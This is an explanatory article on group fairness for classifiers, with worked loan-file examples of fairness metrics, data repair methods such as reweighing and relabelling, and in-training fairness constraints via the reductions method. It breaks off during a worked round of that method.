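# Combining data repair before training with fairness constraints during training

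## Group fairness and the two places to intervene

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, for example loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Lenders, employers and courts use classifiers that learn from past records. Such a model can be accurate on average and still refuse one group far more often than another, or make far more mistakes about one group than another. Group fairness requires some statistic of the model's decisions, such as the approval rate or the error rate, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Developers can pursue it by changing the data before training, changing how the model learns, or doing both.

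Individual fairness, another family of definitions, is based on the principle that similar applicants should receive similar predictions. This can conflict with group fairness. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that equal group rates may require different treatment for two similar people from different groups. Group measures are more common in applied work, largely because a developer can compute them from the model's outputs and the recorded outcomes. Individual fairness needs an agreed measure of how alike two people are, which is hard to obtain.

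### From records to decisions

The data is a table with one row per person. Each row contains features (income, debts, years in the current job), a label that records an outcome, and usually a protected attribute, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. The favourable label is the outcome that benefits the person, such as a loan approval. The privileged group is the one with the systematic advantage, and the other is the unprivileged group. The choice of protected attribute depends on the application. In the German Credit data, a standard test file of 1,000 borrowers, researchers often compare people over 25 with younger people.

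A training algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the label from the features with as few errors as possible. The rule usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The developer then checks the decisions on test records not used in training. Deleting the protected attribute does not make the rule fair, because other features often predict that attribute. For example, a postcode may predict race well enough for the model to behave as if it had the race column.

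Developers can intervene at three points:

- Pre-processing changes the training table before the algorithm sees it: the weights of the rows, the labels, the rows themselves or the features. Reweighing and relabelling belong here. "Data repair" is a convenient name for the whole class.
- In-processing changes the training itself, by building a limit or a penalty on group disparity into it. Such a limit or penalty is a fairness constraint, and the reductions method is one way to impose it.
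- Post-processing leaves the data and the trained model alone and adjusts the outputs, for instance with a different threshold for each group.

Where to intervene depends partly on what the developer can access. In *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Nagireddy, Singh and colleagues (2023) explain that pre-processing suits a developer who can modify the training data, in-processing suits one who controls the training, and post-processing needs only the model's predictions. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 publications and found that in-processing was the most common approach, with 212 publications using it, compared with 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing. Seventy publications applied several techniques together, and 47 of those intervened at more than one stage.

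### Measuring the gap

Take a lender with a file of 1,000 past applicants, 500 in each group.

| Group | Applicants | Favourable label | Unfavourable label | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0.60 |
| Unprivileged | 500 | 150 | 350 | 0.30 |

The base rate is the share of a group that carries the favourable label in the data. The selection rate is the share to which the model gives the favourable label. Write A for the group, Y for the label in the file and Ŷ for the model's decision, with 1 as the favourable value. The selection rate of group g is then P(Ŷ = 1 | A = g), and three measures follow from it:

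- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = privileged) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = unprivileged)
- Statistical parity difference, or simply the gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = privileged) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = unprivileged)
- Disparate impact ratio: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = unprivileged) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = privileged)

Parity means a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1. A negative gap means the disparity favours the unprivileged group, though some software subtracts in the other order, which flips the sign. The same formulas work on the labels if Y replaces Ŷ. Before training, the loan file already has a label gap of 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 and a label ratio of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5.

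The ratio comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* the Supreme Court ruled against hiring requirements that disadvantaged applicants by race without mentioning race, and the legal doctrine of disparate impact grew from that decision. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, advocated a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) turned this rule into a definition for data sets, with a threshold of 0.8. The ratio has since become a general convention in fairness research, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). The loan file's ratio of 0.5 is well below the threshold.

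A low ratio alone does not prove that a lender broke the law. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that business necessity can excuse a disparity in hiring. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that the rule is the wrong test statistic for a legal case, which needs a proper comparison population and a causal link. Federal enforcement has also declined. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. In October, two organisations sued over the consumer finance regulator's cuts to three protections in the rules on equal access to credit, according to an announcement from the plaintiffs' side (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

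*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises the habit of computing one number on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold, because that number is noisy for small groups. With 500 applicants per group, the standard error of the 0.30 gap is about 0.03. With 20 per group, it would be about 0.15, and chance could easily account for half the apparent gap.

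Selection rates don't reflect whether the model's decisions match the labels. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced two further criteria that take the labels into account. The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable label whom the model selects. The false positive rate is the share of people without that label whom the model selects.

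- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = privileged) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = unprivileged)
- Equalised odds: the equality above, and also P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = privileged) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = unprivileged)

Equal opportunity is the weaker condition, because it leaves the false positive rates free.

### What a perfect predictor does

Suppose a model reproduces every label in the loan file, so it approves 300 privileged and 150 unprivileged applicants. Its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so it meets equalised odds exactly. But its selection rates are 0.60 and 0.30, so it fails demographic parity by 0.30, the same gap as in the labels.

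Any model that meets demographic parity on this file must make some predictions that differ from the labels. If it selects 225 people (45%) from each group, it must reject at least 75 privileged applicants who have the favourable label and approve at least 75 unprivileged applicants who do not. At this minimum, 150 predictions (15% of the file) differ from the labels, and the true positive rates are 0.75 for the privileged group and 1 for the unprivileged group. The minimum stays at 150 for any common selection rate between 0.30 and 0.60, though the mix of rejections and approvals changes, and it rises outside that range.

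Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can treat a perfect prediction as discriminatory, which they think makes little sense if the label records what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. They add that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each.

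The objection depends on how reliable the labels are. Suppose the loan file records the decisions of past loan officers, who held unprivileged applicants to a stricter standard. A perfect predictor would copy that standard and still satisfy equalised odds, which is computed against the same decisions. Demographic parity does not need trustworthy labels, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as one reason why many legal and professional frameworks adopt it. A lender therefore has to decide how much of the 0.30 gap reflects real differences in ability to repay and how much reflects past treatment. None of the formulas can settle that, and the answer determines whether changing the data counts as a correction or a distortion.

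### Why the criteria conflict

The clash between equalised odds and demographic parity is not peculiar to perfect models. A group's selection rate is an average of its two error-related rates, weighted by its base rate:

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

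gap in selection rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

For the loan file, a model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in each group has a gap of 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the true and false positive rates are equal. In the second case, the model selects people with and without the favourable label equally often. Bargh and colleagues give an example with 8,000 mortgage applicants, where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. Their classifier preselects 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group, so it satisfies both criteria but identifies repayers no better than a random draw would.

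A second conflict came to light through COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups: the same share of those who received it went on to reoffend. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and its equality across groups is predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because the quantities obey an identity. With p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the true positive rate,

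FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate unless prediction is perfect. Base rates differed in the COMPAS data, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

Suppose that in each group in the loan file, the model approves 80% of applicants with the favourable label, and 80% of its approvals are correct. It then approves 240 privileged applicants correctly and 60 wrongly, and 120 unprivileged applicants correctly and 30 wrongly. Since 200 privileged and 350 unprivileged applicants have the unfavourable label, the false positive rates are 0.30 and about 0.09. The model satisfies equal opportunity because the true positive rates are equal, but it violates equalised odds because the false positive rates differ.

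*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, of the people in a group who score 0.7, about 70% have the outcome. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those cases approximately holds. In the loan file, a score of 0.6 for every privileged applicant and 0.3 for every unprivileged one is calibrated but fails both balance conditions.

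*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this result. It proves that when base rates are unequal, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three classical notions of fairness: equal score distributions, equal error rates and equal meaning of a score across groups. It also proves that features with no group information, both overall and within each outcome class, carry no predictive signal. Approximate fairness remains possible, but the trade-off grows with the difference in base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) attributes the conflict between error rates and predictive parity to the assumption that behaviour is fixed, and shows that changing the stakes of the classification can remove the conflict.

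Adding a second fairness step cannot avoid these theorems, because they hold however the model was built. Data repair can equalise the base rates in the training data, but it doesn't change the base rates among future applicants. A developer has to choose which criterion matters before asking whether one step or two will serve it better.

### What counts as a combined pipeline

A combined pipeline repairs the data, then trains a model on it under a fairness constraint. The lender might first alter the file to shrink the label gap from 0.30 towards 0. It would then train a model on the altered file, with a limit on how far the selection rates may differ. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) call any such series, in which each step's output is the next step's input, "cascaded interventions", and they include post-processing as a possible third step.

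Repairing data and then constraining training is different from making a chain of separate decisions, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) considers a firm with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally qualified on average, which holds 20 interviews and makes 2 hires. If the interview stage favours minority applicants threefold, the firm expects to interview 15 majority and 5 minority candidates and, if it then hires evenly, to hire 1.5 and 0.5. If the hiring stage instead favours the majority threefold, the expected hires return to the applicants' original proportions, at 1.8 and 0.2. Stages that are each fair by their own standard can also add up to an unfair process. For example, an interview stage that judges CVs evenly will screen out someone who suits the job but has a poor CV because nobody taught them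 to write one.

Designers of a chain must therefore decide where to require fairness. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (2019) distinguishes local fairness, which must hold at every stage, from global fairness, which applies only to the final selection and permits more precise choices. More generally, Dwork and Ilvento showed in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that a system built from fair classifiers may be unfair, and that classifiers that seem unfair can sometimes form a fair system.

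In a combined pipeline, the data repair step produces a training file, and only the finished model approves or refuses applicants. No applicant drops out between the steps, so there is one set of decisions to measure. Ghai and colleagues accordingly applied their interventions using the training records and computed the fairness measures on separate test records.

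## Repairing the data before training

Data repair turns the lender's file of past applicants into a new training file in which group membership is less strongly related to the other columns. Most ordinary training algorithms can use the new file, so the lender can usually keep its existing software. Repairs differ in which columns they change. Some must also process every new application, so the lender has to know the applicant's group when it decides.

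### Reweighing

Reweighing needs only the group and the label of each row. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give every row with group a and label y the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The weight is the share of rows that would have this group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually have them. In the loan file, half the applicants are privileged and 45% have the favourable label, so if the two were independent, 22.5% of applicants would be privileged and have the favourable label. The actual share is 30%, so the weight is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75.

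| Group | Label | Rows | Weight | Weighted rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Favourable | 300 | 0.75 | 225 |
| Privileged | Unfavourable | 200 | 1.375 | 275 |
| Unprivileged | Favourable | 150 | 1.5 | 225 |
| Unprivileged | Unfavourable | 350 | 0.786 | 275 |

Reweighing leaves every label and feature unchanged and adds a column of weights. The training algorithm counts each error in proportion to its row's weight, so wrongly refusing a creditworthy unprivileged applicant counts as 1.5 errors, twice as much as the same mistake about a privileged one. Kamiran and Calders therefore classify reweighing as a kind of cost-sensitive learning.

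For algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data until each combination reaches its weighted count, here by copying some of the 150 unprivileged favourable rows and dropping some of the 350 unfavourable ones. Their "preferential" version copies and drops the rows closest to the decision boundary, on the theory that past discrimination mostly affected borderline cases. They tried it on the Census Income data, which records whether each of 48,842 people earns over $50,000. The gap between men and women in a decision tree's predictions fell from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

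The effect of the weights on an ideal learner is easy to derive. Suppose the learner has the group among its inputs and knows the true probability q that an applicant with given features, in a given group, has the favourable label. Approving that applicant has an expected weighted cost of w(a, 0) × (1 − q), and refusing has an expected cost of w(a, 1) × q. Approval is cheaper when

q > w(a, 0) / (w(a, 0) + w(a, 1))

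The right-hand side is 1.375 / 2.125, or about 0.65, for the privileged group and 0.786 / 2.286, or about 0.34, for the unprivileged group. Without weights, both thresholds would be 0.5. Reweighing therefore acts like a separate threshold for each group, although the lender never sets one by hand. A model without the group column can only approximate these thresholds through features that correlate with the group.

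*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that the most accurate classifier under a limit on the demographic parity or equal opportunity gap applies a separate threshold to each group. It also proves that changing the proportions of the group-and-label combinations is enough to lead an ideal learner to that classifier. But the correct proportions depend on the chosen limit and the distribution of applicants' probabilities, while the reweighing formula uses only the four counts, so the thresholds of 0.65 and 0.34 are not guaranteed to close the gap. The formula guarantees that group and label are independent in the weighted file, but this guarantee does not extend to the trained classifier's decisions. The documentation of AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, accordingly describes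 the weights as ensuring fairness "before classification".

### Searching for better weights

If the formula does not give the best weights, a developer can search for better ones. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates found so far. Each candidate is a set of weights between 0 and 2, one for every combination of group and label, so the loan file would need four weights. The search starts with 20 random candidates. It trains a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) with each candidate and scores the forest's predictive performance and disparity on held-out parts of the training data. After 50 generations, it has tried 1,000 sets of weights.

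Saini and colleagues compared these with 1,000 forests that used the Kamiran–Calders weights and 1,000 that used equal weights, with only the random seed varying within each group. They used 11 data sets and split each into training and test records in 20 ways. For every method they found the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one objective without losing on another, and measured how much of the space of possible trade-offs the front covered.

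| Objectives | Data sets on which evolved weights beat both alternatives |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and demographic parity | 10 of 11 |
| Ranking quality and demographic parity | 7 of 11 |
| Ranking quality and false negative rates | 5 of 11 |
| Accuracy and false negative rates | 2 of 11 |

Ranking quality here is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank people with the favourable label above the rest. The formula's weights did not differ significantly from equal weights under either fairness measure.

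That last result is weaker evidence against the formula than it looks. The formula produces one trade-off, which barely changes with the random seed, while the search produces a thousand different ones, and that variety raises its score on a measure of coverage. Saini and colleagues also drew the fronts from test-set scores. A lender has to choose its model before it knows those scores, so it should expect a smaller benefit. The experiment is good evidence for tuning the weights, though tuning requires training the model many times.

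Tuning a model to improve a single fairness metric can leave the disadvantaged group no better off, as Saini and colleagues show with an example of six people in two groups. Before the change, the model selects nobody in group A, the disadvantaged group, and three of the four people in group B, a gap of 0.75. Afterwards it still selects nobody in A and only one person in B, which reduces the gap to 0.25 while accuracy stays at 0.67.

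### Relabelling

Relabelling changes some of the labels themselves. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, an online textbook chapter, presents it as an attempt to mitigate historical bias, such as a stricter standard that past loan officers applied to one group. The method of Kamiran and Calders, which they call massaging, works in four steps:

1. Train a model on the original file and use it to score every applicant's chance of the favourable label.
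2. List the unprivileged applicants with the unfavourable label, highest score first. These are the candidates for promotion.
3. List the privileged applicants with the favourable label, lowest score first. These are the candidates for demotion.
4. Change the labels of the top M people on each list.

The number M comes from the label gap and the group sizes:

M = gap × (privileged rows × unprivileged rows) / all rows

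For the loan file, M = 0.30 × 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 75. The lender promotes 75 unprivileged applicants and demotes 75 privileged ones, which leaves 225 favourable labels in each group and keeps the total at 450. Kamiran and Calders prove that 150 is the minimum number of changes. A model's predictions had to differ from the same number of labels under demographic parity.

The training algorithm receives 1,000 unweighted rows, 150 of which have new labels. To limit the damage from relabeling, the method uses a ranking to select labels near the decision boundary, which could plausibly have gone the other way. In the paper's example of ten job applicants, it promotes a rejected woman with an estimated 40% chance of acceptance and demotes an accepted man with a 69% chance. But the scores come from a model trained on the suspect labels, so they may carry over other biases in those labels.

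Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that relabelling is more intrusive than reweighing. If the label records whether a borrower repaid, the relabelled file is wrong about 150 people. But relabelling had a stronger effect in their tests. On the Census Income data, relabelling and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and low disparity, and reweighing did somewhat worse.

### Correlation tuning

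Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, leave the labels alone and change the group column. Their method, correlation tuning, takes privileged applicants with the favourable label at random and records them as unprivileged. It relies on the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables that is 0 when they are unrelated. In the loan file, the phi coefficient between group and label is about 0.30. Setting it to zero gives the number of rows to change:

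k = (300 × 350 − 200 × 150) / 550 ≈ 136

The first product is the number of privileged applicants with the favourable label times the number of unprivileged applicants with the unfavourable label. The second is the product of the other two counts, and 550 is the number of unfavourable labels in the file. After the change, the file lists 364 privileged applicants, 164 of them with the favourable label, and 636 unprivileged applicants, 286 with the favourable label, so the favourable rate is 45% in both groups.

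A second version searches for the number of rows that minimises a sum of prediction errors and disparity measures. It can overshoot or undershoot zero correlation to offset proxies, which are features that stand in for the group.

Xiao and colleagues tested both versions on ten tasks from five data sets, with six types of model and 20 runs each. The average reductions in disparity are given below, alongside those for MirrorFair, a post-processing technique that was the strongest existing method overall.

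| Method | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation tuning, formula | −57% | −41% |
| Correlation tuning, search | −47% | −51% |
| MirrorFair | −51% | −42% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the unprivileged group's true positive rate rose by 17% with the formula and 15% with the search. The gap in selection rates fell by only about 0.05 in absolute terms on average, because many tasks had small gaps to begin with. The five competing methods did not include reweighing or relabelling, so the experiment did not test whether correlation tuning improves on either.

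The experiment also measured how repairing the data for one protected attribute, such as sex, affected a second, such as race. Correlation tuning changed the gap in selection rates for the second attribute by less than 1%, while Fair-SMOTE, which generates artificial rows to balance the data, nearly doubled that gap.

The method changes only the group column, so it has no effect on an ordinary model trained without that column. The repair can work only if the lender lets the model use the applicant's group. A fairness constraint applied later would also measure disparity using group labels, some of which the repair has changed.

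### The disparate impact remover

All the repairs so far leave the features untouched. The disparate impact remover of Feldman and colleagues instead keeps the labels and shifts each feature until it has the same distribution in both groups. For each feature, it finds every applicant's rank within their own group and replaces their value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint of the two values.

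Take the credit scores of five applicants from each group in the loan file:

| Rank in group | Privileged | Unprivileged | Full repair, both groups | Half repair, privileged | Half repair, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 540 | 500 | 520 | 530 | 510 |
| 2 | 600 | 540 | 570 | 585 | 555 |
| 3 | 660 | 580 | 620 | 640 | 600 |
| 4 | 720 | 620 | 670 | 695 | 645 |
| 5 (highest) | 800 | 700 | 750 | 775 | 725 |

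After full repair, the score carries no information about the group. The order within each group stays the same, but the order across groups can change. For example, an unprivileged applicant who scored 620 starts below a privileged applicant who scored 660 but ends up 50 points above.

The repair level λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair) and sets how far each value moves:

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

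The half repair in the table uses λ = 0.5, which halves the distance between the groups at every rank. Feldman and colleagues also tried moving values by rank instead of by amount. This version can change the order of people within a group, but it gave similar results.

A model trained on repaired scores needs repaired scores as input, so the lender must know each new applicant's group. In the table, a score of 540 becomes 520 for a privileged applicant and 570 for an unprivileged one. Where the law forbids using the protected attribute in individual decisions, the lender may be unable to use this method. However, the groups used for ranking do not have to be the protected ones. Feldman and colleagues cite the Texas rule that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university. It ranks students within their school, which correlates with race.

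The guarantee is stronger than for reweighing or relabelling, because it covers any model that uses only the repaired features. It depends on how well anyone could guess the group from those features. The balanced error rate is the average of the error rates on the two groups when a model tries to make that guess, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A classifier that approves a share β of the unprivileged group and at least β / 0.8 of the privileged group fails the four-fifths rule. Its decisions can then serve as guesses, with "approved" read as "privileged". The balanced error rate of those guesses is at most

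(1 + β − β / 0.8) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

If no model can predict the group with an error at or below the bound, no classifier with approval rate β can fail the rule. For β = 0.30, the bound is 0.4625. A lender could therefore test repaired data by training the best model it can to predict the group, although a weak model would give false reassurance.

The loss in accuracy from repair varies a great deal between data sets. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the balanced error rate. Full repair lowered it from about 74% to 72% on the Adult income data (also called Census Income), but from about 72% to 50% on German Credit, which is no better than guessing. Training on some partly repaired versions of the data also reversed the disparity, giving a disparate impact ratio above 1. The method works only on features with a natural order, so the researchers dropped columns such as occupation.

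### Optimised pre-processing and learned representations

The repairs above follow fixed recipes. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, treat the repair itself as an optimisation problem. The input is the joint distribution of group A, features X and label Y, with the features sorted into a finite number of categories. The output is a randomised rule that turns each applicant's features and label into new ones, X′ and Y′, and keeps the group as it is. The rule solves:

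- Minimise Δ(P(X′, Y′), P(X, Y)), the distance between the repaired and original distributions.
- Discrimination constraint: |P(Y′ = y | A = a) / T(y) − 1| ≤ ε for every group and label, where T is a target distribution of labels.
- Distortion constraint: E[δ((x, y), (X′, Y′)) | A = a, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c for every combination of group, features and label, where δ is the cost of changing a record.

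Suppose the lender takes the overall favourable rate of 0.45 as the target and sets ε = 0.1. Both groups' repaired rates must then lie between 0.405 and 0.495. The lowest possible ratio between them is 0.405 / 0.495, or about 0.82, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

The distortion constraint protects individuals. Without it, the rule could replace every applicant with a random draw from the whole population and still meet every other requirement perfectly. The lender can forbid particular changes, such as turning a very low credit score into a very high one, by giving them an infinite penalty. The constraints can also contradict each other. To lift the unprivileged rate from 0.30 to 0.405, the rule has to change at least 15% of that group's unfavourable labels. If the lender allows each label at most a 10% chance of changing, the problem has no solution. When a solution exists and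 the distance measures are convex, standard software can find the best one.

New applicants have no label yet, so the lender transforms only their features, which again requires knowing their group. Calmon and colleagues concede that a model which also uses the group may count as disparate treatment, the legal term for using a protected attribute directly in a decision. They show that if such a model closely reproduces the repaired label probabilities, the limit on discrimination also holds for its average output probabilities. The limit is not guaranteed for yes-or-no decisions made with a threshold, because two groups with the same average score can still have different shares above a cut-off of 0.5. Calmon and colleagues tested the method on recidivism and income data and report that it controlled discrimination, distortion and loss of information at the same time.

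Learned fair representations, which Zemel and co-authors introduced in 2013, also balance three aims, but they replace an applicant's features with new, intermediate ones, and the model then trains on these. As Calmon and colleagues describe it, the method limits group differences in the intermediate features, measures distortion as the distance between original and transformed features, ignoring the label, and judges usefulness by the performance of one particular classifier. Optimised pre-processing, by contrast, constrains the label rates directly and does not tie the repair to one model.

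### Why repaired data do not guarantee fair predictions

A repair can remove all the disparity in the training labels without changing the model's decisions. Suppose the lender's only feature is a credit check. In both groups, 80% of applicants with the favourable label and 20% of those without it pass the check. A model trained on the original file approves everyone who passes, because most of them have the favourable label. It approves 280 privileged and 190 unprivileged applicants. The gap in approval rates is 0.18, as in the earlier example with the same true and false positive rates.

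After reweighing, each group has 180 weighted favourable rows and 55 unfavourable ones among applicants who pass, and 45 and 220 among those who fail. The two groups now have identical weighted counts, and the best rule is still to approve everyone who passes. But 280 people in one group and 190 in the other still pass, so the gap remains 0.18. Reweighing changes no decisions because no applicant's probability lies between the old threshold of 0.5 and the new one for their group. Relabelling 150 applicants doesn't change the rule either. With a finer score, some applicants would fall between the thresholds and the gap would shrink, though not necessarily to zero.

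The credit check acts as a proxy here, because passing it is more common in one group. Kamiran and Calders showed how much proxies matter by training decision trees on unrepaired data with and without the protected attribute:

| Data set | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
| Census Income | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
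| Dutch Census 2001 | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

Deleting the column removed a large part of the disparity only in the Dutch data. Repairing the features one at a time doesn't eliminate proxies completely either. After repair, income and debt might each have the same distribution in both groups, but rise together in one group and move in opposite directions in the other. A model that combines the two features could still predict the group.

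The effect of a repair also depends on the type of model trained afterwards. Kamiran and Calders relabelled a dataset and then trained nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the majority label of the k most similar past cases. As they raised k from 1 to 19, accuracy and disparity both rose. A model with a small k follows individual labels, including the changed ones, but a larger k averages many of the changes away. Reweighing has trouble with very flexible models instead, because a model that fits every training row makes no training errors for the weights to magnify.

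Finally, every repair relies on estimates from a limited sample. Suppose the lender's file had 500 privileged applicants and only 20 unprivileged ones, 6 of them with the favourable label. The weight for those six rows would be about 1.96. Two more favourable labels, a difference that could easily arise by chance, would lower the weight to 1.48, and two fewer would raise it to 2.92. Optimised pre-processing has the same weakness because it must estimate the full distribution of groups, features and labels, and many combinations may occur only a few times.

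## Constraining the model during training

A fairness constraint acts on the model's decisions, which data repair controls only indirectly. This matters because training can add disparity of its own. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) describe a test on Census Income data in which the gap between men and women was 0.19 in the labels but 0.34 in the predictions of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model. They attribute the increase to learners favouring general patterns and discarding rare ones, since women with high incomes were rare in the data.

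### The constrained problem

In-processing methods solve some version of the following problem, in which the developer chooses the limit ε:

minimise the error rate, subject to disparity ≤ ε

The reductions method measures disparity as each group's distance from the overall selection rate. For demographic parity, the constraint is

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a

Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, a guide to an open-source fairness package, points out that the gap between two groups can reach 2ε, because one group can be ε above the overall rate while the other is ε below it. A lender who wants a gap of at most 0.10 should therefore set ε to 0.05. The package also accepts a limit on ratios. If each group's rate must be within a factor of 0.9 of the overall rate, the disparate impact ratio is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

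Equalised odds requires the same kind of limit twice, once among people with the favourable label and once among people without it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) covers both criteria and many others. Its approach cannot cover predictive parity or calibration, because these average over the people who receive a given prediction, and that set changes with the model.

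### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues reduce the constrained problem to a series of ordinary training runs, each with different costs for errors. They begin with the Lagrangian, which adds a price for breaking each constraint to the error rate:

L = error rate + Σ λₖ × (disparityₖ − ε)

With two groups there are four constraints, because each group's selection rate can be too high or too low. Each constraint has a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0, which sets how heavily violating it is penalized. Subtracting a group's "too low" multiplier from its "too high" multiplier gives a net multiplier for that group, λₐ, which is positive if the group's selection rate needs to fall.

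The solution is the equilibrium of a game between two players. One chooses the classifier and wants L to be small, and the other chooses the multipliers and wants L to be large. The algorithm approaches the equilibrium in rounds:

1. Start with equal multipliers. They cancel within each group, so the first model is an ordinary unconstrained one.
2. Convert the current multipliers into costs for each training row, and train a model on those costs.
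3. Measure the model's disparity on the training data. Increase the multipliers of the constraints it breaks relative to the others, keeping their total below a bound B.
4. Average the models and the multipliers from all rounds so far. Stop if neither player could gain more than a small tolerance ν by changing strategy. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The costs in step 2 follow from the Lagrangian. Approving one more person in group a raises that group's selection rate, and it also raises the overall rate by a smaller amount. If pₐ is the group's share of the file, the costs for demographic parity are

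cost of refusing = 1 if Y = 1, otherwise 0

cost of approving = (1 if Y = 0, otherwise 0) + λₐ / pₐ − (sum of the net multipliers)

Only the difference between the two costs affects training, so each row needs just a label (the lower-cost decision) and a weight (the size of the difference). Any training algorithm that accepts weights can be used, and it needs no information about the constraint.

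### One round on the loan file

Suppose the multipliers have reached +0.1 for the privileged group and −0.1 for the unprivileged group. Because they sum to zero and each group makes up half the data, approving a privileged applicant adds 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 to the training loss for that applicant, and approving an unprivileged applicant subtracts 0.2.

| Group | Label | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Weight | Weight under reweighing |
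|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Favourable | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Privileged | Unfavourable | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.375 |
| Unprivileged | Favourable | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Unprivileged | Unfavourable | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.786 |

With these costs, the ideal learner from the reweighing example approves a privileged applicant when (1 − q) + 0.2 < q, or q > 0.6, where q is again the true probability of the favourable label. For an unprivileged applicant, the threshold is 0.4. These costs move the thresholds in the same direction as the reweighing weights, which gave 0.65 and 0.34. Reweighing calculates its weights once from the file, while the reductions method keeps adjusting its costs until the model meets the constraint.

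In the credit-check example, reweighing left the gap at 0.18. Among applicants who pass the check, the probability of the favourable label is 0.86 for privileged applicants and 0.63 for unprivileged ones. Among those who fail, it is 0.27 and 0.10. Thresholds of 0.6 for privileged applicants and 0.4 for unprivileged ones change no decisions, so the gap is still 0.18 after this round and the multipliers keep growing. When they reach about ±0.36, the privileged threshold is 0.86, and approving a privileged applicant who passes gives the same loss as refusing one.

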